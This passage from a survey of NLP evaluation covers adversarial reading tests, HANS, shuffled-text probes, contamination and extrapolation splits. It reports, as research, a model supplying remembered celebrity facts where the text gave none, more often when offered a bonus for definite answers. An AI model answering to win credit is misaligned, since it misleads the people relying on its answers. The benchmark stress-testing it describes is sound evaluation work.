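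Knowing where a pattern holds shows where a rule based on it will stop working, but doesn't settle whether using the rule is a fault. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", so the test maker has to say what the test is for.

### Sentences that only look relevant

Researchers first tested reading programs for shortcuts by altering the passages. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added a sentence to the end of SQuAD passages. The sentence shared many words with the question but did not answer it.

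The researchers built each sentence from the question. For "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?", their software replaced "ABC" with "NBC" and "domestic" with "foreign". It then combined the altered question with a stock answer, "Central Park", to form a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution." Five crowd workers each produced a version with corrected grammar, and three others removed versions that were still ungrammatical or that contradicted the right answer. The researchers used the remaining version that led the model to its worst answer.

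Adding a sentence to each passage lowered the average F1 of sixteen published models from 75.4 to 36.4 on 1,000 SQuAD questions. The researchers examined four of the models more closely. When the added sentence caused one of them to miss a question it had previously answered correctly, its new answer came from that sentence 96.6% of the time. The models did better when the original passage repeated a run of words from the question. For one model, 41.5% of the questions it still got right shared four consecutive words with the original passage, compared with 21.0% of those it now got wrong. We would expect these results if the models look for the part of a passage most like the question.

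People's F1 on the same material fell from 92.6 to 79.5, even though the test was not meant to fool them. Most of this drop comes from counting only the worst result across up to five versions of each item. Someone who gets 92.6% of items right would get all five versions right only 68% of the time (0.926⁵) if the errors were independent. When the researchers instead added one sentence chosen at random, people scored 89.2 and the four models between 39.0 and 46.9.

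Training on altered passages raised one model's F1 on them from 34.8 to 70.4, but the gain mostly disappeared when Jia and Liang moved the added sentence to the start of the passage and changed the stock answers. The retrained model scored 39.2 on these passages, compared with 34.3 without the extra training. It had apparently replaced one shortcut with another, learning to ignore the last sentence and reject the old stock answers. All sixteen models are older than BERT, so their scores don't show how current models perform.

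### The HANS test

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, guessed that models had learned from MNLI to answer "entailment" when the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. They then built pairs on which that rule would fail. Training on MNLI encourages the rule, because 2,158 of the training pairs support it and only 261 contradict it.

Their test set, HANS, contains 30,000 pairs generated from 30 templates. It covers the general rule and two narrower versions. The rule gives the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. The table shows how BERT did after fine-tuning on MNLI. Chance is 50% because HANS treats "neutral" and "contradiction" as a single label.

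| A premise entails... | Pair on which the rule fails | BERT when the rule is right | BERT when the rule is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| any complete clause or phrase in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

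BERT scored 84% on MNLI. Three other models scored between 1% and 11% on the HANS pairs where the rules give the wrong answer. These low scores are more informative than scores near 50% would have been, because a model that simply guessed would get about half of the pairs right. A model that gets nearly all of them wrong must be following something that reliably leads to the wrong answer.

The pairs were not easy for people either. Crowd workers got 76% right and three linguists got 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the rule gave the right answer (75%) or the wrong one (77%), so they were not following it.

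When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the MNLI training set, BERT scored almost 100% on HANS. To check whether it had only memorised the templates, they left some kinds of pair out of the training set and tested BERT on those. BERT did well on some of them. But when the training set contained passive premises only in pairs without entailment, BERT got 0% on pairs in which a passive premise did entail the hypothesis, probably because it had learned that a passive premise never entails anything. On another team's test, which swaps the two sides of a comparison, the extra training raised BERT's accuracy from 28% to 73% on short pairs but only from 26% to 33% on long ones.

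### Shuffled and missing words

A tester can remove material that a reader should need, instead of adding misleading material. In the 2018 experiment that produced the "when" example, Sugawara and colleagues cut the questions in twelve datasets to their first few words. On SQuAD, their model had an F1 of 77.2 with full questions, 44.6 with the first four words and 25.0 with the first two. On MCTest, another model got 34.3% right with full questions and 34.9% with only the first word, so it seems to have barely used the questions.

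They also found that for 76% of the SQuAD questions, the answer was in the sentence that shared the most words with the question. The model's F1 was 80.6 on these questions and 66.4 on the rest. They classed a question as hard if its answer was not in that sentence and the model got no credit when given only the question's first two words. Only 16% of the questions were hard, and the model's F1 on them was 45.2.

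They conclude that the field may have overestimated its progress. However, part of the drop on hard questions follows from the definition of "hard", which excludes every question the model got right by luck when it saw two words. This effect can be large. On MCTest, the model got 4.3% of the hard questions right, which is too far below the 25% expected from guessing to be explained by difficulty alone.

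A later experiment avoided this problem by altering every item. Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, tested BERT on ten datasets with twelve kinds of deletion and shuffling, each matched to a skill. Dropping pronouns, for example, removes what a reader needs to work out who "she" is. If even one model still answers correctly, the question does not require that skill. A model's failure is only weak evidence that the skill is required, because another model might succeed.

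| | SQuAD (F1) | RACE (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Original passage | 91.5 | 68.8% |
| Sentences in random order | 90.3 | 66.8% |
| Function words ("the", "of", "not") removed | 80.7 | 62.0% |
| Words shuffled within each sentence | 62.1 | 59.7% |
| Words shuffled across the whole passage | 35.9 | 51.7% |
| No passage | – | 41.0% |

BERT trained on normal text kept an average of 95.4% of its score across the ten datasets when the sentences were in random order, 89.2% without function words and 78.5% with the words of each sentence shuffled. Training on passages with shuffled sentences raised its F1 on such SQuAD passages from 62.1 to 82.4.

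Such percentages overstate how much a model gets from shuffled text, because they include what it can score without the passage. On RACE, BERT kept 75% of its accuracy when the researchers shuffled all the words in the passage, but it got 41.0% of the questions right with no passage. The shuffled words added about 11 points, and putting them in the proper order added another 17.

The researchers also gave people 20 questions from each dataset that BERT had answered correctly in their original form. Without function words, people could answer all 20 SQuAD questions and 19 of the 20 from RACE. BERT could answer most of them too, but a hidden shortcut isn't needed to explain this, since the questions don't depend on function words. With the RACE passages completely shuffled, people could answer only 6 of the 20, while BERT answered 15. One of these passages was about a teacher who greets each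 pupil individually with praise. BERT correctly chose "He praises his students one by one", although the jumbled text seemed to give people no way of telling. The researchers suspect that clues in the answer options, and in how these relate to the words of the passage, helped BERT.

### Shortcuts or memorisation in large language models?

Unlike the models above, a prompted language model has not trained on the benchmark's training set, but its training data may include the test items, taken from the web. If it can still label an MNLI pair after all the nouns are deleted, it may be using a shortcut or recognising a pair it has seen before. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (November 2026), Talman and Chatzikyriakidis set out to decide between these explanations.

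They tested eight large language models on MNLI and on ANLI, an inference dataset whose writers had to find hypotheses that fooled strong models, which leaves less room for simple clues. Since the models started from different scores, they calculated the share of its above-chance performance that each one retained:

R = 100 × (s₁ − c) / (s₀ − c)

Here s₀ is accuracy on the normal items, s₁ is accuracy on the altered items and c is chance, which is 33.3% with three labels. An R of 0 would mean that the model had dropped to chance. RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned on MNLI, scored 87.8% on normal items, which is 54.5 points above chance. It retained 72% of that margin when the nouns were removed. This implies an accuracy of about 72.5%, close to the measured 72.8%.

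| | MNLI, normal | MNLI, R without nouns | ANLI, normal | ANLI, R without nouns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8% | 72 | 56.1% | 24 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3% | 70 | 61.6% | 19 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8% | 68 | 51.4% | 14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9% | 63 | 75.2% | 29 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5% | 56 | 71.4% | 26 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2% | 49 | 57.7% | 25 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2% | 47 | 55.6% | 25 |
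| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7% | 36 | 63.6% | 23 |
| Grok 4.7 | 71.8% | 43 | 77.9% | 38 |

Every model retained more on MNLI than on ANLI, and for all but Grok 4.7 the difference was at least 13 points. The two OLMo 3 models were trained on the same data, and the larger one retained about as much on MNLI as the smaller one.

Most R values for the language models include a correction for answer bias. With nouns removed from the items, many models gave the same answer to almost every item. Muse Glimmer 30B did so for at least 96% of the MNLI items. Such a model may still give the contradiction label a higher score on some items than on others, but its bias toward one label hides the difference. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis therefore took the model's score for each label, subtracted that label's average score over all items, and chose the label with the highest remainder.

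Suppose a model's scores average 0.70 for "neutral", 0.20 for "entailment" and 0.10 for "contradiction". On one item, its scores are 0.60, 0.15 and 0.25, so its uncorrected answer is "neutral". Subtracting the averages gives −0.10, −0.05 and 0.15, so the corrected answer is "contradiction". The correction does not use the answer key. DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained 22% on MNLI by raw accuracy and 49% after the correction. The figures for Mistral Large 3 and Grok 4.7 are uncorrected because these models do not provide scores for their answers.

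To test for memorisation, the researchers looked for signs that the models had seen the items:

- They hid one word in each item and asked Qwen3.8-27B to supply it. When the word appeared nowhere else in the item, the model recovered it about as often on ANLI as on MNLI.
- They measured how probable a model found the least likely words of each item, since a model tends to find text it has seen less surprising. OLMo 3 32B was most familiar with two of ANLI's three parts, whose passages come from Wikipedia. Qwen3.8-27B showed no such pattern.
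- They searched the training data of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for exact runs of 13 words. They found over 70% of the premises in the Wikipedia-based parts of ANLI but only 21% of those in MNLI. Long hypotheses hardly ever turned up for either dataset.

None of this can explain why the models retain more on MNLI, since their training data contained, if anything, more of ANLI's text. The researchers also compared premises they had found in the training data with premises they hadn't. The difference was statistically clear in only 7 of 80 comparisons, and not always in the same direction. Chance alone would produce about 4. The search could miss reworded copies, so it doesn't prove that the benchmark was absent from the training data.

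The researchers found evidence of shortcuts by dividing the MNLI items by whether a simple classifier could label them from the hypothesis alone. Without nouns, OLMo 3 32B lost 7.5 points less on the items that the classifier could label than on the rest. Without the premise, it lost 18.1 points less. When the researchers kept only nouns and verbs, which removes "not", "no" and "never", the model lost slightly more on these items than on the others. The smaller OLMo 3 model and Qwen3.8-27B showed the same reversal. The four models that the researchers could access only through their providers did not show this pattern on MNLI, and the reason is unknown. They may use other clues, such as shared words, or they may have memorised some of MNLI.

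Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tried to resolve this uncertainty with new items. They took premises from Wikipedia pages written after 1 September 2026 and had two other language models write hypotheses for them, some following MNLI's instructions and some following instructions that ruled out the best-known clues. Fourteen volunteers labelled the items, and the researchers kept only those whose labels matched the intended one. This left 368 items: 168 in MNLI's style, 148 without the clues, and 52 pairs made from successive versions of Wikipedia sentences. If memorisation had kept scores up on MNLI, the advantage should vanish on items that no model could have seen.

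| Range across models | MNLI style | Without the clues |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal items | 98–100% | 93–98% |
| R without nouns | 50–75 | 37–57 |
| R with only nouns and verbs | 42–59 | 62–74 |

All eight models retained more of their performance on the MNLI-style items when the nouns were missing, but all seven tested with only nouns and verbs retained less. This reversal is the best evidence for shortcuts because it occurs just when the words that carry the clues are gone.

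The experiment has weaknesses. Most items had only one volunteer's label, and the two styles differ in other ways, such as hypothesis length. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the difference without nouns was only 53 against 49. The models also retained 37% to 57% on the items without the clues, far more than on ANLI, so the known clues can't explain all of it. Unknown clues may remain, or the verbs, adjectives and numbers that are left may contain enough real evidence to answer an easy item.

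Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, was the exception on the old benchmarks. It did better on ANLI than on MNLI, and without nouns it retained nearly as much on ANLI (38%) as on MNLI (43%). These results are weak evidence that reasoning frees a model from shortcuts, because the researchers tested Grok on only 400 items per task and did not correct for answer bias. On the new items it behaved like the other models, retaining 50% on those in MNLI's style and 42% on those without the clues.

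Models can also use knowledge of a subject to answer correctly without the evidence provided. Researchers removed the evidence from 1,519 yes/no questions in BioASQ, a biomedical test, and found no sign that the questions contained useful clues or that the models had memorised them. Five models still retained 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, on a measure unaffected by a tendency to answer "yes", most likely because they had learned the relevant biology.

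### When a failure misleads

Geirhos and colleagues describe rats in a maze that seemed to distinguish colours, which rats see poorly, but were smelling the paint. To avoid such mistakes, comparative psychologists follow Lloyd Morgan's 1903 advice not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one is enough. Geirhos and colleagues propose the same rule for machines, so that nobody credits a program with a high-level ability when a shortcut explains its success.

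Failures need to be interpreted with similar care. Linguists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what they do on a particular occasion. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to comparisons of people and machines in 2020. In 2022 Samuel Bowman, one of the makers of MNLI, warned against underclaiming, or describing language systems as less capable than they are. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank wrote in 2024 about task demands, the things a test requires besides the ability it is supposed to measure.

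On HANS, BERT got 0% on pairs that only swapped subject and object, such as "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors". But another researcher had found that BERT was good at making verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues think that BERT probably had the information about who had visited whom, but that training on MNLI had not taught it how that information bears on entailment. BERT improved quickly with extra training, which fits this explanation, although the extra pairs may also have taught it something new.

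Crowd workers who took HANS got about a quarter of the pairs wrong, and 105 of the 200 participants failed at least one control question as simple as whether a sentence follows from itself. The researchers excluded those participants, who could probably understand "The doctor saw the lawyer" but had stopped paying attention. When a program fails a difficult item, researchers should run the same kind of check, using items that make the same incidental demands but do not require the ability being tested.

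One variant that Jia and Liang tried comes close to being such a check. They added ten common English words in no sensible order instead of a sentence resembling the question. They searched for the words that misled the model most, without drawing on the question. The average F1 of four models still fell from 75.7 to 46.1, so some of the errors that looked like blind word matching may have been caused by strange text. When the added sentence resembled the question, the models took 96.6% of their new wrong answers from it, which is better evidence of matching.

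DeepSeek-V4-Pro retained 22% before correction and 49% after it, which shows how much a side demand can matter in a current model. Without nouns, the model could still tell many of the items apart, but it gave nearly all of them the same label. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also warn against concluding from their results that language models do not understand sentence pairs. On the new items without the known clues, all eight models got at least 93% right when the text was intact. These items were easy, and volunteers typically labelled each in about 21 seconds, so the result does not extend to harder inferences.

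## Extrapolation splits: testing beyond the training data

HANS exposed BERT's word matching by breaking a pattern that MNLI's training and test items share. An extrapolation split does something similar within a single dataset. The tester divides the items by a chosen property rather than at random, for example by training the model on shorter items and testing it on longer ones.

In test theory, "extrapolation" also means using a test score to make a claim about performance outside the test, a step in Michael Kane's theory of validity arguments. A school extrapolates in this sense when it expects pupils who did well in a reading exam to cope with a history textbook. A good score on an extrapolation split may support such a claim but doesn't guarantee it. A program that trained on short sentences and passed a test on long ones could still fail on contracts. But a firm whose documents all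 come from one source can learn a lot from a random split of those documents.

### Why a random split can mislead

The claim that a program comprehends text covers texts in general, including texts unlike the ones it trained on. With a random split, any accidental pattern in the training items also appears in the test items, so a program that has learned the pattern can score as well as one that has learned to read. Extrapolation splits are meant to keep the pattern out of the test items, so that the two programs get different scores.

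Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, used this argument against the then-standard practice of fine-tuning language models on a benchmark's training set and testing them on items from the same source. A model that always takes "not" as a sign of contradiction, for instance, will miss that "the man is awake" entails "the man is not sleeping", but a random split would rarely expose the mistake.

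Linzen also thinks the usual comparison between models and people is unfair, because people don't get hundreds of thousands of practice items before the test. He proposes that experts write test items that simple tricks can't solve, and that nobody fine-tune a model on the benchmark used to test it.

He also objects to the amount of pretraining. By his estimate, Google's T5 model trained on about 130 billion words, while a person encounters fewer than 100 million before adulthood. This gap matters to anyone who wants machines to learn language as efficiently as children do, but it matters less to the question of comprehension, because a program could need a thousand times more text than a child and still understand what it reads.

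The last step of the argument is the weakest, because a split removes only the patterns that change with the chosen difference between training and test items. If a tester trains a model on SNLI's short hypotheses and tests it on the long ones, "nobody" will still signal contradiction, because the same crowd workers wrote both. A model can therefore score well on the split while still using shortcuts. A low score doesn't prove that it used one, since the new items may be harder.

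### Splitting by length, likelihood and similarity

Splitting by length is easiest, because the tester only has to count words. In *Benchmarking Long-tail Generalization with Likelihood Splits*, Godbole and Jia (2022) proposed splitting by how unusual the text is. They used GPT-2, an early language model, to calculate the probability of each item's text, and put the least probable items in the test set. For SNLI, they used the probability of the hypothesis given its premise and label, so that a hypothesis counted as unusual only in relation to the sentence it went with. They kept the three labels equally common in the training and test sets.

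The language model RoBERTa-large got 9.5% of SNLI items wrong with random splits and 17.6% wrong with the likelihood split. On BoolQ's yes/no questions, its error rate rose from 15.6% to 20.7%. A long sentence tends to be improbable just because it has more words, so Godbole and Jia also made splits that put the least probable items from each length group in the test set. These were no easier for RoBERTa-large, so length can't explain the higher error rates.

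A third method splits the data by similarity. A language model can turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. In *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020) picked a random item and put its nearest neighbours in the test set, which left a gap in the training data around that item.

Without such a step, the training and test sets can be more alike than their makers realise. *Evaluating Interpolation and Extrapolation Performance of Neural Retrieval Models* (Zhan, Xie and colleagues, 2022) examined a popular benchmark for search engines and found that 37% of the queries in one year's test set asked for the same thing as a training query. One pair was "average wedding dress alteration cost" and "average cost for wedding dress alterations". When the researchers regrouped the queries by similarity,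 scores on queries unlike the training ones were a good guide to performance on a separate, new test set, while scores on similar queries were a poor one. This result connects the two senses of extrapolation, although it concerns finding documents rather than reading them.

The way a dataset is split can greatly affect a model's accuracy. Godbole and Jia tried several splitting methods on SPIDER, a dataset for translating questions into database queries. The table shows the accuracy of a small version of T5 on each split.

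| Test items | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 78.6% |
| Least probable questions in each length group | 71.3% |
| New combinations of known parts | 66.2% |
| Least probable questions | 66.0% |
| New query templates | 60.1% |
| Longest questions | 50.0% |

### Recombining known parts

People who learn a new verb, "to dax", immediately understand "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. Readers depend on it because most sentences they read are new to them.

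Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested extrapolation with SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands that a program must translate into actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times. They trained small neural networks from scratch. When they split the commands randomly into training and test sets, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. When they trained networks on commands requiring up to 22 actions and tested them on commands requiring 24 to 48, the best result was 20.8%.

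In a third test, the networks learned "jump" only as a single word, along with many commands using other verbs, and then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". Lake and Baroni write that the networks "fail spectacularly" when a task requires this kind of skill.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation, because the actions in an answer depend little on one another. A simple model can therefore sometimes do well without combining meanings in any interesting way. SCAN can also make models look worse than they are. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment that added verbs to SCAN's training data. Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, then got close to perfect accuracy on the "jump" test. Training on only a handful of verbs gives a network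 little evidence that verbs are interchangeable.

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, set out to measure how compositional a split is. They used a set of rules to generate CFQ, a dataset of 239,357 questions, mostly about films. The program has to translate each question into a database query. The dataset's atoms are the individual rules, and its compounds are combinations of rules. A program might train on "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?" and then be tested on "Did Christopher Nolan direct Goldfinger?", which combines familiar parts in a new way.

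A good split should therefore have similar atoms in both sets and different compounds. Let *p* be a compound's share of the training set and *q* its share of the test set. The compound divergence is

D = 1 − Σ p^0.1 × q^0.9

where the sum runs over all compounds. D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no compound in common. For atoms, the formula is the same except that both exponents are 0.5.

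Suppose a dataset has four kinds of question, with these invented shares:

| Compound | p (training) | q (test) | p^0.1 × q^0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who directed ...? | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.062 |
| Did ... produce ...? | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.062 |
| Who produced ...? | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.361 |
| Did ... direct ...? | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.361 |

The last column adds up to about 0.85, so the compound divergence is only 0.15, even though the common questions in one set are the rare ones in the other. With both exponents at 0.5, it would be 0.40. Keysers and colleagues chose the small exponent for *p* because they cared more about whether a compound occurs in training at all than about how often it does. If the training set had only the first two kinds of question and the test set only the last two, every product would be 0 and the divergence would be 1. In both cases "who", "did", "direct" and "produce" are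 equally common in the two sets, so the atom divergence is 0.

To build a split, a program adds questions to the training and test sets one at a time, choosing each to keep the two divergences close to their targets. Three types of network, trained on about 96,000 questions, scored 97% to 99% on random splits and 15% to 19% on the splits with the highest compound divergence, about 0.7. Across many splits, accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose. Compound divergence explained 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, while differences in length between the two sets explained 11% to 22%. A typical error was to leave something out, such as the word "female" in a question about a female Spanish film producer.

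Later systems do much better. According to *Can Constructions "SCAN" Compositionality?* (2025), several methods reach perfect or nearly perfect scores on SCAN and similar tests, but they rely on extra training data or on special architectures that nobody has shown to work at scale elsewhere. In *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models*, Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues (2022) prompted a large language model to break each question into parts and build the query step by step. This method achieved the best result on CFQ at the time, using 1% of the usual training data. But the researchers designed the procedure, so the prompt supplied some of the ability that the test was meant to measure.

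Ordinary fine-tuning still gives mixed results. In *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) fine-tuned two language models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Depending on the training method, the models averaged 79% to 84% on CFQ's hardest splits but only 12% to 23% on SCAN's longer commands. Both are small models from 2024, so their scores don't show what the strongest current models can do. Drozdov and colleagues report that, with suitable prompts, large models could already solve tasks like SCAN in 2022. A low score after fine-tuning may reflect the training method as much as what language models can do.

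### Do hard splits predict errors on new texts?

Søgaard and colleagues tested whether a hard split shows how badly a model could do in practice, which would help testers who can't collect new data. Their seven language tasks included labelling parts of speech and predicting which emoji goes with a tweet. They compared scores on random splits, splits that kept the longest sentences for the test, and the similarity-based splits described above. They also tested each model on new samples from similar sources, such as tweets from the following day.

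Random splits overestimated performance on new samples in every task. In one task, a program had to detect whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words in a sentence. With random splits, BERT avoided 81% of the errors that guessing would produce. On new samples, it avoided only 45%. The harder splits gave estimates closer to performance on new samples on average, but models still did worse on new samples than on the length-based split in five of the seven tasks, and worse than on the similarity-based split in four.

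The new samples may have been less similar to the original data than Søgaard and colleagues assume. For the word-swapping task, they trained on one collection of books and tested on books from Project Gutenberg, most of which are old enough to be out of copyright. For parts of speech, they trained on the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on a Chinese news agency. But people who use these programs would expect them to handle such texts, so the result is still a warning. Any split of existing data contains only the kinds of text that somebody has already collected.

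None of the seven tasks was reading comprehension. The best evidence on reading comprehension comes from Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*. They made four new test sets for SQuAD, following the original procedure as closely as they could, including the instructions and the time allowed per paragraph. One set used new Wikipedia articles, and the others used *New York Times* articles, Reddit posts, and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They then tested more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard.

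The new Wikipedia set tested whether developers had tuned their models to the original test set by submitting to it for years. If they had, later models should have lost more than earlier ones on the new questions. They didn't, and the average loss was only 1.5 points of F1. Changing the source of the text had a larger effect.

| | *New York Times* | Reddit | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average drop, models (F1 points) | 3.8 | 14.0 | 17.4 |
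| Average drop, people (F1 points) | 0.1 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The human scores came from the researchers themselves, who first practised on 500 questions from the training set. They also lost 2.7 points on the new Wikipedia questions, so reviews were barely harder for them than unfamiliar Wikipedia articles. The researchers found that differences in answer type, question grammar and the reasoning required explained very little of the models' losses.

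This experiment changed the texts but not how workers wrote the questions, so if the workers' habits left clues in SQuAD, the same clues are probably in the Amazon questions. The drops therefore measure how much the models depended on Wikipedia's style and subjects. The models may have kept using other shortcuts on all four sets.

### Three objections

An extrapolation split may require something that people can't do either. Lake and Baroni admit that people might not manage very long action sequences. When they gave their best network the number of actions each answer needed, its accuracy on the long commands rose from 20.8% to 60.2%, so much of its difficulty came from ending its answers at the wrong point. Such errors are poor evidence that it hadn't learned "jump" and "twice". Godbole and Jia raise a similar problem with new types of text, which may require skills that nobody could learn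 from the training data.

The solution is to give people the same test, as Miller and colleagues did. Their human scores show that people can answer questions about reviews. Keysers and colleagues instead made sure that every rule in the test also appeared in training. This makes the test solvable in principle, but it doesn't show how well a person would do after seeing the same examples.

Another objection is that models may keep their ranking when the test changes, so only their absolute scores are misleading. Miller and colleagues provide good evidence for this. Scores on SQuAD predicted scores on the Amazon questions well, with a straight line explaining 89% of the variation. The top model on SQuAD came fifth on Amazon, the second stayed second, and the model in 93rd place came 95th. Each extra point on SQuAD went with about 1.36 extra points on Amazon, so the better models lost fewer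 points on the new test. Someone who only wanted to choose the best model could have used the original benchmark.

Rankings don't always hold on new data, however. When Søgaard and colleagues removed one component from their program for labelling parts of speech, it did worse on random splits but better on the new sample. Zhan and colleagues found that one family of search models nearly matched another on queries like the training ones, but fell behind on different queries. *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* reports that benchmarks meant to measure the same compositional ability have ranked models differently, and treats this as a sign of poor construct validity. Rankings seem most likely to hold when only the source of the text changes. Even then, a claim that a program comprehends what it reads depends on how well it does, not just on whether it does better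 than other programs.

The third objection is that the choice of split is arbitrary. One model's accuracy on SPIDER ranged from 50.0% to 71.3% depending on which items Godbole and Jia kept for the test, and the data give no reason to treat any one figure as the true one. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, reviewed 449 papers containing 619 experiments on generalisation and found no real agreement on which kind matters. Some researchers wanted to know where they could safely use a model. Others asked whether it generalised as people do, had learned the intended task, or worked equally well for different groups of people.

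This objection applies to any single split presented as the test of generalisation. It is weaker when the tester states what the score is supposed to show. A company that wants to use a model on customer reviews has a reason to test it on reviews. To test comprehension in general, the tester can use a theory of reading to judge which differences between training and test texts shouldn't matter. A reader who can follow a character's mistaken belief about a bottle of wine should also be able to follow one about a stolen painting. Several splits chosen this way would be more convincing than one, because a shortcut that works on one may fail on another.

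### When the training data are most of the web

All these splits depend on knowing what the program was trained on. A tester can still separate a benchmark's long items from its short ones before prompting a large language model, but the model's training data probably already include millions of long sentences. The data may also include test items or close variants of them, which researchers call contamination.

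Developers usually look for contamination by searching the training data for strings of words or characters that also appear in the test. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for items that share a test item's content but not its wording. They studied Olmo 3, a language model whose training data are public, and searched all the data from the later stages of its training and a 1% sample of the earlier data. They used embeddings to find texts similar to test items, and another language model to judge whether solving one would be enough to solve the other.

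They found such duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short programming exercises, and for 76% of those in CodeForces, a benchmark of problems from programming contests. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. One MBPP problem is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data contained another function that does this with different variable names. But flattening a list is a common exercise, so some of the overlap may just be because MBPP's problems are ordinary.

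Spiesberger and colleagues tested how duplicates affect scores on MuSR, a benchmark of stories followed by questions that take several steps of reasoning. They had found no duplicates of its items in Olmo 3's data. They took half of the 250 items, wrote four variants of each with the same logical structure, and mixed these into 10,000 training examples. They then tested three models on the other half. After ten rounds of training, models trained with the variants scored 10 to 11 points higher on that half than models trained without them.

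Training on items similar to some of those in a test can improve a model's performance on the test's other items, even those with no duplicate in its training data. Fine-tuning on a benchmark's training set has much the same effect. Soft contamination can therefore unintentionally turn a test of a prompted model back into something like an i.i.d. test.

The size of the effect in practice is uncertain. The researchers chose four variants per item to match the rate they had estimated for MBPP, but they did this for 125 items at once, so 5% of the training examples resembled MuSR. Few benchmarks are likely to make up that much of a real training set. Part of the gap for Olmo 3 also arose because the model trained without variants got worse. The researchers call gains like these shallow when they don't extend to related tests. Olmo 3 did not improve on a related set of detective stories, but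 it already scored near chance there, so the test could hardly have shown whether its reasoning had improved. With MBPP, training on variants also raised scores on a different programming benchmark from 55% to 67%, which looks more like real learning.

Spiesberger and colleagues discuss a deeper objection to their own project, that developers may not need models that extrapolate if they can train them on every common task. The usefulness of current models suggests that this works. The researchers accept the point but want developers to be open about taking this approach. If a model does well because its training covered nearly everything, its score is evidence that it can handle familiar kinds of text, but less reason to trust it with unfamiliar ones.

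### Answering from memory instead of the passage

Models can also answer from facts learned in training, and several experiments have measured how often they do. Fang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LASTINGBENCH*, gave models the questions from three multi-hop datasets without the accompanying passages. GPT-4o answered 41% of the HotpotQA questions exactly right and 27% of those from MuSiQue.

They also changed questions so that the original answer should no longer be correct, and gave the models the original passages. On HotpotQA, Claude 3 Haiku still gave the old answer 40% of the time and GPT-4o 18%. Fang and colleagues regard all of this as leakage from the benchmarks, but HotpotQA's questions are about facts in Wikipedia, which a model could have learned without seeing the questions. The distinction hardly matters for a reading test, since in both cases the answer didn't come from the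 passage.

These models are one or more generations old, and newer ones seem to follow the text more faithfully. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on short invented texts about people who shared their names with 995 public figures. In some texts, the person's job, age and country differed from the public figure's. The models recognised 93% to 99% of the names, yet none ever gave a remembered fact that contradicted the text.

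Other texts, such as one about someone joining a community choir, left these details out. The models had to answer from the text alone, so the right answer was "impossible to determine." Yet GPT-5.6 Luna gave the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often when the text named the celebrity than when it used an invented name. For age, the difference was 14.9 points. Of these answers, 98.6% were true of the celebrity, so anyone checking them against the facts would have marked them correct. The model gave the celebrity's details even more often when offered a bonus for definite answers. An ordinary reading test that gives no credit for "impossible to determine" creates a similar incentive.

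### Testing without knowing the training data

Instead of splitting a dataset, researchers can test a model on text that didn't exist when it was trained. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, for example, built 368 inference items from recent Wikipedia pages. Such items can't be in the training data word for word, but this is no longer certain for later models once developers collect the web again. A new page may also describe old facts, and a new question may have the same structure as thousands of old ones.

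Fictional or altered passages can prevent a model from answering correctly from memory. Fang and colleagues rewrote the parts of each passage that contained the answer, changing "Dubai" to "Mars" in one example. Scores fell by up to 30%. Some of that drop may have come from the strangeness of the new passages, because the method selects rewrites that clash with what a model learned in training. Scores fell less when the researchers substituted a random answer instead.

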